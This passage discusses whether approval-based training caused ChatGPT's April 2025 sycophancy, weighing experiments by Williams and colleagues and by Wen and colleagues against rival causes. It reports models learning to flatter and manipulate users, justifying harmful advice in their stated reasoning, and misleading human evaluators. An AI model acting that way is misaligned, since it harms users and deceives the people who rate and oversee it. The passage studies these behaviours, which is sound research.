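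Williams and colleagues gave another language model conversations like those used in training. It could recognize the more obvious harmful answers but often missed subtler ones. The researchers point out that only the developer can run this check properly, because outsiders don't have the training conversations.

Asking the model for an explanation didn't help much. When the researchers had it write out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. So if an assistant in a donated chat explains why it flattered someone, that explanation is poor evidence of the real cause.

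### From a possible cause to the actual one

Courts distinguish between general and specific causation. Williams and colleagues provide evidence of general causation by showing that training on users' approval can make a model manipulative. They got similar results with Google's Gemma 2 models, including one more than three times the size of the Llama model. Their experiment can't establish specific causation, which here would mean showing that approval ratings made ChatGPT sycophantic in April 2025.

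Several differences limit what these experiments can show about ChatGPT. The simulated users gave approval according to rules the researchers wrote, which were unrealistic in some conversations. In the main experiments, approval was the only reward, while OpenAI combined it with other signals that could have cancelled out its effect. OpenAI's models were also different, and the company hasn't published the thumbs ratings it used. An outsider who trains an open model on made-up ratings may therefore learn very little about ChatGPT's ratings.

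Williams and colleagues reply that it may be enough for a small minority of users to behave like the simulated ones. They also cite research by Wen and colleagues in which models learned to mislead the human evaluators who rated their answers to factual and coding questions. This research makes the mechanism more believable, but it also supports a rival explanation for ChatGPT's behaviour, because it suggests that paid raters can reward misleading answers too. Williams and colleagues say it remains unclear how much sycophancy comes from reinforcement learning and how much was already present after pretraining. In their political conversations, the model agreed with users a great deal even before the researchers trained it on approval.

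A better experiment would train two copies of an open model on the same data, for the same number of steps, and add real users' ratings to only one. Researchers could then look for differences that other causes wouldn't produce. Williams and colleagues suggest one such difference, flattery that varies from user to user. A model can learn this from users' ratings because a user's messages reveal something about that user. It usually has no information about the paid rater who will score its answer, so paid raters' scores can teach it only the kinds of flattery that work on raters in general.

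If ChatGPT had begun to tailor its flattery to individual users on 25 April, that would have suggested the thumbs signal was responsible. But the update's changes to memory could also have explained it, because memory helps a model adapt to individuals too. Researchers could have reduced this problem by testing new accounts with no history. To settle the question, OpenAI would have to retrain the April model without the thumbs signal, keep everything else the same, and publish how often each version flattered people.
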